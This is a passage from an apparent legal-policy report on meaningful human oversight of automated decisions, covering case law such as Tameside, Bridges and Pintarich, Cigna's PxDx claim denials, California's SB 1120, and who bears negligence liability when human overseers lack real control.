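Laboratory studies hold most of the workplace constant, so they miss many of the reasons why oversight fails. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 assumptions that it considers mistaken or misleading and gives an example against each:

| Assumption | Example against it |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the expected conditions | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
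| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of serious illness |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms |
| A supervised system does not make automated decisions | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's predictions of reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Advisers on England's 2020 exam grades could not change the algorithm |
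| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system they had little training on |
| Operators have suitable ways to override the system | Polish job centre staff had heavy workloads, and some managers discouraged overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice led clinicians to choose worse antidepressant treatments |
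| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Many oncologists lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM Watson's unsafe recommendations |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a tool that predicts domestic violence |
| Operators are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television before a fatal crash in 2018 |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff worked to targets that put the number of debt notices above accuracy |

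These examples show how oversight can fail but not how often, since the EDPS chose them to make a point. They are still useful because employers control many of the causes. A company can give staff authority, time and training, and stop rewarding them for speed, without waiting for better evidence from psychology. But nearly all the examples involve people who failed to stop a bad result. The EDPS mentions human bias and slowness but says much less about reviewers who overturn good results, so a company that corrected every assumption on the list could still have too high an f.

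The EDPS also defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that "improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system". It disclaims any legal interpretation, but its definition would be a demanding legal test. If quality means accuracy, the lender's employees would fail when they raise the number of errors from 50 to 68, however carefully they read. They could still meet the ICO's five criteria, because the two regulators define "meaningful" differently.

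Other definitions fall between these. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it appropriately, up to the point where the person and the system together do better than either alone. Only the third explicitly includes errors that people introduce. A law that judged overseers only by the errors they detected would reward a reviewer who intervened constantly.

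### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments gave the person much the same information as the machine. Gaudeul and colleagues did so deliberately, limiting their AI to the facts that the professionals would also see. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes one of the best reasons to involve a person. A loan officer who phones an applicant may learn that a missed payment was the bank's own mistake. The officer could then correct errors that even a careful reading of the file would not reveal, and we can infer little from the figures for d above about how many such errors there are.

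The experiments also do not test whether oversight gives people a hearing, respects their dignity or gives them someone to hold responsible. The applicants for jobs and loans in the Joint Research Centre's experiment never spoke to the professionals who chose between them, and the patients in the diagnostic trials existed only on paper. An official who listens to a rejected applicant with an open mind but wrongly upholds the refusal has given the applicant a hearing without correcting the error.

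The findings can help in judging responsibility by showing what a competent person would probably have noticed, but they cannot show whether a person ought to answer for a machine's decision. If most experienced radiologists accept a certain kind of wrong suggestion, a court that blames one of them for doing so is applying a standard that most of the profession would fail.

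## Judgment that the law already demands of officials and doctors

An applicant loses the special safeguards of UK data protection law once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. If that person is a public official, older rules still require the official to have really made the decision. In 1970, for example, an English court quashed a housing minister's refusal to let a company dig for gravel on farmland, because the minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.

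In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales cites that case alongside several related rules. The person named in a statute must make the decision, and may listen to advisers but not let them dictate the result. Officials must also consider everything relevant, ignore what is irrelevant, and be willing to depart from a policy when a case calls for it. These rules were not written for computers, but an official who accepts a computer's score without examining it would probably break most of them.

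The strongest case against a dedicated legal concept of meaningful human oversight is that the law already specifies who must exercise judgement. Courts have decades of practice in determining whether those people did so or merely signed off. On this view, software that recommends a decision is one more adviser, and a new definition would at best repeat what courts already require and at worst give officials fewer requirements to meet.

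Sales suggests that, under the older rules on discretion and delegation, a public body could lawfully use an automated system if a human decision-maker can show real oversight "rather than just as a token gesture", has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. This is a judge's view given in a lecture, so it isn't binding. His conditions are close to the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful involvement. Their wording also resembles the 2018 guidance from EU data protection authorities, so newer data protection law may have helped to shape his reading of the older rules.

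The comparison with a human adviser also has a weakness. A minister can ask a civil servant where a figure came from, but may be unable to get an explanation for a software recommendation. Software can also repeat one mistake in thousands of cases, while a civil servant's mistakes affect only the files that person handles. An official who relies on software therefore needs to know something about the software itself.

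### The duty to inquire

English law has a rule about what officials must find out before they decide. It comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, a House of Lords case reported in 1977. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies it to AI. (The Huq who argues against a general right to a human decision is a different author.)

Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils in a hurry before the school year began. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to return to the earlier scheme.

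The House of Lords ruled against the Secretary of State. Lord Diplock asked whether he had put the correct question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed. The correct question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and it was not enough to think that the selection procedure would be unsatisfactory. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

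Samiul Huq argues that the same duty covers decisions that an official makes with the help of AI. Oliver Butler, whose work Huq draws on, calls such tools augmented decision-making systems. The software offers a recommendation or a first classification, and a person reviews it and acts on it. The public authority remains responsible for the decision, and Huq thinks it must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the software.

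For software, Lord Diplock's questions become whether the tool assesses what the statute requires officials to decide, and how often it is wrong. Homelessness decisions show why both matter. English councils owe more help to homeless people in "priority need", which includes those who are vulnerable because of old age, illness or disability. The legal test for vulnerability is whether the applicant would be significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person who became homeless.

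Suppose a council buys software that scores applicants for vulnerability, and the developer trained it on the council's past files. The software then predicts what earlier housing officers would have decided. If those officers tended to underrate mental illness, so will the software, and it could predict their decisions very accurately while misjudging which applicants are vulnerable.

Suppose also that the developer truthfully says the software is right 92% of the time. Of 400 applicants, 80 are vulnerable. The software misses 24 of them and wrongly flags eight others, making 32 mistakes in 400 cases, or 8%. But it has missed 30% of the people the law is meant to protect. A council that asked only for the overall accuracy would not know this, and on Samiul Huq's argument a court could hold that the council lacked information central to its decision.

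A rejected applicant can ask the council to review the decision. Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* points out that the reviewing officer has a statutory duty to reconsider the case actively and independently, and warns that handing parts of that judgement to AI could reduce the duty to a formality. If the officer consults the software that produced the first answer, the review may repeat any mistake the software made.

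The duty to inquire suits oversight in one respect, because the authority can meet part of it centrally. A council can test the software once and tell its staff the error rates and which applicants the software handles badly. But testing before launch would not be enough. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research that associated systems giving direct answers with growing reliance over time, after which people became worse at spotting even obvious errors. A council would need to check again whether its officers can spot errors after a year of good recommendations.

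### How strict the courts should be

The difficulty with *Tameside* is that it requires little of public bodies. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the public body itself should mainly decide what to find out. A court will intervene only if no reasonable public body could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

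Samiul Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, argues that this duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the ordinary rationality standard is enough, and suggests that courts could instead review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests.

Samiul Huq replies that courts can keep the existing standard, because the information needed for a rational decision already depends on the circumstances. The more an official relies on a recommendation, the more they need to know whether it is any good. The Court of Appeal has also held that relevant information matters more when an authority has wide discretion. Sales similarly suggests that an authority's duty to inquire under *Tameside* might include reasonably examining the risk of bias in its software.

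The two approaches would often lead to the same result. A council that never asked about errors should lose under either. The results would differ if the council asked, received a reassuring figure from the developer, and bought the software. Under the rationality standard, a judge who found the figure unconvincing would still have to accept that a reasonable council might have trusted it. Craig's approach would let the judge examine the figure more closely. Samiul Huq's approach is easier to fit into existing law, but Craig has the better argument when housing, liberty or immigration status is at stake, because a council that has already paid for software has little reason to look for evidence against it.

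### A letter without a decision

Insisting on human judgement does not always help the person affected. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had asked the tax office to cancel the interest on his debt. He received a letter accepting a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including interest. He paid, but the tax office then told him it had not agreed to cancel the interest and he still owed it.

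An official typed details into a system that produced letters from a template, and did not check the letter before it went out. The Full Court of the Federal Court held, by two to one, that the letter was not a decision. In the majority's view, a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it, and nobody had reached the conclusion about the interest that the letter expressed.

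Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must adapt when technology has changed how agencies make decisions. The practical objection to the majority's view is strong. The taxpayer could not know what the official was thinking, and he had relied on an official letter to arrange a large payment. A rule that seems to protect people from thoughtless automation had allowed the agency to disown a letter generated by its own computer.

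The rule can help or hurt a person, depending on what the machine decided. The letter favoured the taxpayer, so the missing mental process worked against him, but if it had refused his request, he could have used the majority's reasoning to argue that nobody had considered it yet. The EU Court of Justice avoided this problem in *SCHUFA* by treating an automated score as a decision so that the applicant's rights would apply.

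The problem also arises in English law, where Sales says courts will have to decide whether a system's output is a "decision" in the legal sense. He adds that nobody should assume that a power to delegate to a human official also permits delegation to a machine. Parliament could deal with this statute by statute. Some Australian laws, including those on social security, already treat a computer's decision as if the responsible official had made it. This settles who is answerable without requiring a definition of meaningful oversight, but it doesn't mean that anyone has considered the decision more carefully.

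### The police and the face matches

The Court of Appeal considered human checks directly in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Two people, at least one of them a police officer, looked at each possible match the software found before anyone took action.

British public bodies have an equality duty, which requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The lower court gave weight to the human check when it found that the force had met this duty. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the duty concerns how a public body considers discrimination, and checking individual matches could not replace that process. The court added that people also make mistakes, especially when they try to identify strangers.

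The force had never tried to find out, through its own tests or anyone else's, whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The judges understood those reasons but held that the confidentiality did not excuse the force, because it could not delegate its equality duty. They ruled against the force because it had not made reasonable efforts to check for bias, without finding that the software was biased.

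The two checkers may well have prevented wrongful stops, which is the main purpose of the AI Act's similar rule on biometric matches. But an officer who correctly rejects a false match doesn't learn whether the software produces more false matches for black people than for white people. The court could see this problem because the equality duty gave it a specific purpose to test against. A general duty of "meaningful oversight" might have led it to the wrong question of how carefully the officers looked at each face.

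*Bridges* is therefore good evidence that existing law can impose demanding requirements, but those requirements depend on which duty applies. Private companies that do not carry out public functions have no equality duty of this kind, and the hypothetical lender does not owe its applicants the *Tameside* duty either.

### Doctors and the Cigna claims

In the private sector, the nearest equivalent to an official's duty is a rule that only a professional may make a certain decision. American health insurance offers a striking test of such rules. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported for the news organisation ProPublica that doctors at the insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. A system called PxDx flagged treatments that did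 not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors then signed the denials.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the documents that ProPublica cited showed more than 300,000 denials in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time. The hypothetical lender's employees have less than 58 seconds per file, almost 50 times the Cigna average.

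Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits that followed misunderstood how the process works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer to one of those lawsuits, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

That lawsuit is a proposed class action in California. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna let its doctors sign off on denials in batches, although its policies said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The plaintiffs' case rests on that promise. Their summary in the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) describes thousands of denials "en masse without meaningful medical review", but the word "meaningful" is their own.

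On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead. The plaintiffs argued that using PxDx contradicted the terms of their health plans, which required a medical director to review medical necessity, according to the insurance broker NFP (2025). ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, gives those who run a plan fiduciary duties to its members. Courthouse News reports that the judge allowed claims for breach of these duties and for unfair competition, given that Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

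The plaintiffs won only in part. The judge dismissed all their claims for unpaid benefits, and he dismissed the fiduciary and unfair competition claims of three of the six named plaintiffs. The remaining claims are mainly about how Cigna made its decisions. That focus suits a promise of medical judgement, because a patient might not be able to prove that a careful doctor would have approved the payment.

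The allegation about 1.2-second reviews remains unproven because the case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In March, the parties agreed that Cigna's witnesses would testify only once for both this case and *Snyder*, another class action about PxDx, in Connecticut.

Even so, the ruling supports the argument from existing law. The judge did not need a statutory definition of human involvement to see a possible difference between a doctor making a decision and a doctor just clicking. The promise also doesn't depend on whether PxDx counts as an algorithm or as AI, so Cigna could win or lose whether or not it is right about that label. Under a law that applied only to AI systems, the parties would first have had to argue over the label.

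But this protection came from the wording of a contract. An insurer that promised "a review process" instead of a medical director's decision would be harder to sue on this basis, and most plan members would never notice the change. Legislators can prevent this by passing a statute that allows only a doctor to make the decision.

### California's answer

California had long allowed only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. The Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) extended this approach to AI from January 2025. Software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. A competent professional must determine medical necessity by considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

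SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, but nobody could consider all of that in 1.2 seconds. Its strength is that it describes the work, so an investigator can ask whether the doctor opened the patient's history, which is easier to establish than whether the doctor's involvement was meaningful. The Act also requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically and to base their decisions on more than group data, so it does not rely on the doctor alone.

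The Act requires a human only when the decision goes against the patient, so an insurer can approve a scan automatically but cannot refuse one automatically. This makes sense as protection against wrongful refusals, but less sense as a way to minimise errors of every kind, since software may also approve useless or harmful treatment. The Act does not cover everyone, because many large American employers fund their staff's healthcare themselves and ERISA largely shields those plans from state insurance law.

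Other states have chosen different rules. Khan (2026) reports in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of American legislation, that a new Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. A 2025 Texas law prohibits the use of algorithms in such denials. Washington's physician starts from the algorithm's answer, while California's has to make the determination. Because suggestions strongly influence doctors, these differences could matter more than the word each legislature uses for review.

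### Many phrases for one person

The variety across other fields is much greater. Khan finds bills that forbid businesses from "solely relying" on AI, bills that make a human the "final" decision-maker, and bills that require them to preserve in-person assistance. Others call for "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" or "intervention". She sorts them into four categories by the role they give the worker:

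| Khan's category | What the person must be able to do, or must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Take some part in the decision | A 2025 Virginia law requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions |
| Worker-in-command | Reject, change or override the output | A proposed federal law would let healthcare workers override clinical software |
| More weight for the worker's evaluation | Gather evidence independently | A 2026 California bill would make employers' reviewers compile their own evidence before decisions such as dismissal |
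| Protected tasks | Perform the task instead of the machine | A 2026 Illinois bill would reserve nursing assessments, care plans and triage to nurses |

Some of this variety reflects differences of purpose. A nurse may override an alert when necessary, while an employer's reviewer must compile separate evidence in every case. Using the phrase "meaningful human oversight" in both laws would hide that difference. Khan herself suspects that detailed rules for particular sectors will provide the strongest protection, and she points to union contracts as models.

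The adjectives are harder to defend, because a judge who has to apply "affirmative review" can only guess how it differs from "meaningful review", and a company that operates in ten states may have to make a separate guess in each. Shared terms would help, even if the duties stayed separate. Khan also describes bills under which any human review of a document, such as a healthcare document, removes the duty to disclose that AI was used. A reviewer's quick glance could then be enough to keep patients from being told.

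Some purposes in the survey have little to do with the person receiving the decision. Many of these bills have union support because they protect workers' jobs and professional authority. One California bill would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, and an earlier version of another would have banned performance targets that press workers to accept a model's recommendations. The ban on targets could also improve oversight, because workers who lose a bonus for every override are less free to reject a recommendation.

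### What existing duties miss

The duties on officials and insurers apply before a decision, but someone usually has to sue afterwards to enforce them. In the Cigna case, the lawsuits followed an investigation by journalists. Patients who received a denial had no obvious way to know how long a doctor had spent on it. Three years after the first complaint, they still had no ruling on whether the doctors had done their job.

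Judicial review, the procedure for challenging public decisions in England, is faster. But Sales notes that claimants must normally act promptly and within three months, and they may need much longer to find out how an automated system works. Courts usually decide on written evidence and rarely order public bodies to hand over documents. They rely instead on the authority's duty to be candid about the facts, which a council can meet without disclosing anything useful if it never investigated its software's errors.

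Systemic faults are especially hard for courts to deal with. The Administrative Court has no formal process for examining all the claims about one algorithm together. In 2021, the Supreme Court also refused to let judges strike down a government policy merely because it created an "unacceptable" risk of unfairness, partly because courts are poorly equipped to assess the statistics. Sales suggests that judges could get around some of these problems by grouping claims, extending deadlines, and making the authority explain its system when there are signs of a wider fault. These changes would be improvements, and judges could make many of them without new legislation.

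Procedural changes would not raise the low standard in *Tameside*, though. Suppose the council learns that its software misses 30% of vulnerable applicants but expects its housing officers to catch them at interview. It has asked the right questions and has a plausible plan, so it has probably made adequate inquiries. If overworked officers follow the software anyway, the oversight has failed even though the inquiry was lawful. An applicant might show that an officer followed the score blindly, but would need evidence of how that officer made that decision. Even a successful claimant often wins only a fresh decision, which can lawfully be the same.

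The law leaves a larger gap in private decisions. A doctor who exercises judgement carelessly may be liable in negligence, and an insurer may have to keep a promise to its members. A rejected borrower has no doctor to hold liable and usually no such promise to enforce. Legislators could give borrowers a right to a decision by a qualified loan officer, similar to the protection in SB 1120, but they would have to decide that lending calls for the same kind of protection as medicine.

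The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is much less confident in existing law. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, drew on evidence from academics, companies, campaigners and regulators, and found the law "patchy and confused". The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), states that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement or intervention, and calls for clearer and stronger rules on automated decisions.

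Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system has not simply shaped. Crick adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The demand for independence goes further than the ICO's draft criteria, which don't cover what the reviewer sees first. Taken literally, it is very hard to meet. Even experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions they had already seen, so the surest way to comply might be to have reviewers form an opinion before they see the system's output.

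The committee asks for much more than better reviewers. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a dedicated AI Bill and a regulator able to take systems off the market. The Bill would set broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. The government had two months to respond.

Most of the gaps that the committee identifies do not concern the work of human reviewers. It found that UK law applies mainly when an organisation starts using a system, which puts responsibility on users more than on designers, and that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones. It also found that people often do not know that AI has affected a decision about them and lack effective ways to challenge it. A definition of meaningful oversight would clarify the rules on automated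 decisions, which the committee wants made clearer, but it would not ensure that rejected applicants know AI was involved.

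## Control and fault when the overseer is blamed

Liability law decides who must pay when a decision causes harm. The person harmed will look for someone to blame, and the overseer is often the easiest to find because their name is on the decision. Blaming the overseer is fair only if they could have prevented the mistake.

### How fault depends on control

In England, someone who sues in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The defendant's control over events matters to each of these elements.

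English law does not generally require people to prevent harm that they did not cause. A duty to step in usually falls on someone who controls the source of the danger or has taken on responsibility for it. An employee whose job is to watch a machine may have taken on that responsibility. To decide whether the defendant was careless, a court asks what a reasonable person in the same position would have done. It also asks whether the harm would have happened even if the defendant had taken care. An overseer's inattention made no difference if the only warning came too late for anyone to react.

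In principle, people are liable only for harm they could have prevented. But courts make more allowance for a defendant's situation than for their personal limits. In 1971, the Court of Appeal held that a learner must drive as well as a competent driver. A court that took the same view of an untrained overseer could find the overseer negligent for missing something only a trained person would notice.

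### How the blame reaches the overseer

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described people in this position as a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, a person can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. This can happen in five steps:

1. A company gives a person formal authority to reject or stop what a machine does.
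2. The company's staffing or design leaves that person too little time, information or practice to use the authority.
3. The machine makes a mistake, the person does not stop it, and someone suffers harm.
4. Investigators struggle to work out why the machine failed, but the log shows exactly who approved the result.
5. The mistake looks obvious in hindsight, so a court or an employer concludes that a careful person would have caught it.

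Negligence law can keep an overseer from being wrongly blamed for a mistake if the court asks whether they had a realistic chance of catching it. That can be hard to establish because the company usually holds the evidence about workload and testing, while the overseer's lapse is on record.

Some overseers can expect blame whatever they do. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin's commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology's Digest, gives the example of social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, or for the bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

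*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing AI agent and approves its proposals to freeze customers' accounts. The book argues that the company using the agent is still responsible for the frozen accounts, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. It offers this as a proposition because no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's reviewer and the company.

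### The crash in Arizona

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel, ready to take over. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reconstruct the last seconds from the official accident report:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone |
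| 5.6 | The car detected the pedestrian, who was crossing the road |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The software had no category for a jaywalker and classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 | The software first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 | The car began a controlled slowdown and gave the driver the first warning |
| 0.02 | The driver took the wheel |

Uber expected the driver to hover both hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, because touching either would switch off self-driving mode. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without needing help. Htin sees the driver's distraction as a typical result of asking someone to watch a machine that nearly always works.

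Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability also fell on the driver, and that the law did not hold the company accountable at all. That seems too strong, because Htin reports that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, although a settlement is not a finding of fault.

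The driver is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than critics suggest. A driver who was watching the road might have seen the pedestrian several seconds before the crash and braked. This driver was streaming a television show, which is worse than letting one's attention drift. However, Uber could have predicted that some drivers would stop watching, and its car gave a warning only 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for anyone to avoid it. Uber and the driver both contributed to the death, but only the driver faced prosecution. A criminal court decides whether the accused is guilty and does not have to divide the loss, so the case is weak evidence of how a civil court would have divided the blame.

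### What fault rules already cover

The best support for relying on ordinary fault rules is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It concludes that courts can apply negligence to AI failures and that, because AI is not a legal person, any liability must fall on the people and organisations that develop or use it. The Taskforce is a government-backed group of lawyers and academics, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its statement does not bind courts, but they are likely to consider it.

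Several parts of the statement could help an overseer who had no real control. Whittaker, who advised the drafters, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an employer can be liable for an employee who wrongfully uses AI, just as for any other wrong at work. Some duties also stay with an organisation no matter who does the work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the example of a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. The hospital is likely to be liable if AI harms a patient, even if allowing its use was not negligent. A&O Shearman adds that an NHS trust in this position would have to seek a contribution from the developer.

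Courts can also look beyond the individual overseer. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), liability for what a system does autonomously depends partly on how someone supervised it or should have supervised it. A judge can therefore ask who should have organised better supervision. If a company failed to keep records that would have shown what went wrong, the judge may also draw conclusions against it.

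But these rules give people reasons to blame the overseer. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong. If the employee did all anyone could have done, the claimant must prove that the employer itself was negligent, perhaps in how it organised the work, so accusing the employee may be the easier way to get compensation from the employer. English law also lets an employer reclaim damages from a careless employee, although employers seldom do.

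Developers may also gain from adding an overseer. Pinsent Masons reports that, under the statement, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for its autonomous actions. A developer could try to reduce that risk by making someone click "approve". The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, created a similar incentive. *Humanwashing* notes that the directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, which encouraged companies to describe their systems as having a human in the loop.

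The statement is also limited by its purpose. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that his team had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be. He acknowledged questions about harm that occurs even when using the AI was reasonable. Strict liability, which does not require fault, applies in England mainly when AI is part of a physical product. Otherwise, if nobody was at fault, the victim bears the loss. The statement also says that negligence law does not appear to have been applied to AI failures yet. It therefore shows that judges can ask whether an overseer had real control, but not that they will do so consistently.

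### A test of effective control

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes a more specific test after comparing Spanish and French law. The central claim, as set out in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), is that the person who signs a decision may not be the one who controls it. Effective control requires:

- access to relevant information;
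- a working understanding of the system;
- a real possibility of contradicting it; and
- effective power to intervene.

A court would ask whether the operator had this control and whether they used it. Records only help to prove whether the operator had control, so they are not a fifth condition.

Silva Urdaneta adds that the claimant must still prove that poor oversight caused the loss, and that an operator's lack of control does not automatically make the deployer or provider liable. The court must determine who controlled the relevant technical and organisational conditions. It could use Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act to help decide what reasonable care required, but breaching them would not be enough for liability.

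This test lists what a court should check before calling an overseer careless, so it does not replace fault. A judge deciding whether the overseer could really contradict the system will probably ask about workload. But "real" and "effective" raise the same question of degree as "meaningful". The list also does not mention time, so courts would have to treat it as part of the third condition.

Htin would change negligence law further. He starts from the Learned Hand formula, an American test under which it is negligent to omit a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

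B < P × L

He would then attach specific duties to the formula. Deployers would have to design the work around what people can do and train staff to handle failures. For example, a judge might write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score. Developers would have to provide systems that people can oversee. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard. Both deployers and developers would have to monitor systems and report failures.

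Htin fears that a law requiring impossible vigilance will turn every failure into a breach by the overseer, but his own formula can protect the overseer, provided the court considers the burden that this person actually faced. He accepts that if software finds patterns no doctor can see, the burden of checking them approaches infinity, and the doctor may not be negligent at all.

His defence for developers is less convincing. Following any widely recognised standard would count as initial evidence of reasonable care, so a developer with complete paperwork might escape liability even if nobody could oversee its product. Checklists for the AI Act have the same weakness.

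### Does a better explanation obscure responsibility?

Chiodo and colleagues classify human involvement using the mathematics of oracle machines, which are programs that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to stop the program does not count.

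They illustrate the resulting types with software that plans a car journey:

| Type | Real questions | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver chooses from several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The driver also decides when to travel, where to stop and what to prioritise |

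They recommend involved interaction to meet the requirements of data protection law and the AI Act, because each question reveals something about what the program is doing. But they argue that this creates an "unavoidable" trade-off, since the more often people and software affect each other's work, the harder it becomes to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. An endpoint action makes the human's part clear but leaves the rest of the process opaque.

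An example shows why they might be right. Suppose three employees each answer one question about a loan applicant, and software approves the loan if at least two answers favour the applicant. All three wrongly answer against the applicant, so the software refuses the loan. The log shows why the loan was refused much better than a single signature would. But the software would still have refused if only one employee had answered correctly, so no single mistake meets the usual test that the loss would not have happened without it.

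The law can already handle this through the principle of material contribution. Mishcon de Reya explains that it can apply when several parties breach their duties and together cause a single harm, even though no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The Taskforce saw no reason in principle not to use it for AI. It may not be needed here, because the same lender employed all three people, and the applicant would have got the loan if they had all answered correctly.

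The trade-off is a practical risk but not unavoidable, because the mathematics is about the number of questions and includes no definition of responsibility or explanation. If the software is deterministic and the lender keeps the answers, an expert can rerun it with different answers and see what changes. This is much harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because nobody knows how an employee would have answered a question the software never asked. Even 20 yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers.

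An endpoint action can also mislead, since a single signature makes it easy to name a person who may not have had any real control. The classification alone does not show how much control the person had, because an employee who can reverse a refusal performs an endpoint action whether they have 58 seconds or an hour. Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient reaction time separately, as one of the ways oversight fails, and say that regulators should consider both the type of involvement and its possible failures.

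They also suggest that courts could draw on cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for, because nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease. Within months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma, so that a victim could recover full damages from any one responsible employer. Dividing liability is fairer to defendants, but the victim loses part of the compensation if one of them cannot pay.

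### Who should pay for the lender's mistake

Suppose the lender's software refuses an applicant because it treats a bank's error as a missed payment. One of the two employees confirms the refusal in under 58 seconds, and the applicant pays £2,000 more for a loan elsewhere.

Under ordinary fault rules, the employee was probably not negligent. Discovering the bank's error would have taken a phone call, and a reasonable person with 500 files to finish that day would not have made one. Missing an obvious error, such as an income missing a zero, might be negligent. If the employee was negligent, the lender could be vicariously liable.

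Silva Urdaneta's test leads to the same conclusion. The employee may have had the power to reverse the refusal and may have understood the software, but lacked the crucial information and had no realistic chance to contradict the result. The lender controlled the staffing and the pace of work.

The Learned Hand formula shows what the lender could have done instead. On the earlier figures, it could have avoided 27 errors a day by having the same two employees check only the files that the software flagged as uncertain, with little burden beyond changing how it assigned the work. The employee had no such option, because spending ten minutes on each file would have left more than 450 of their 500 applications unfinished every day.

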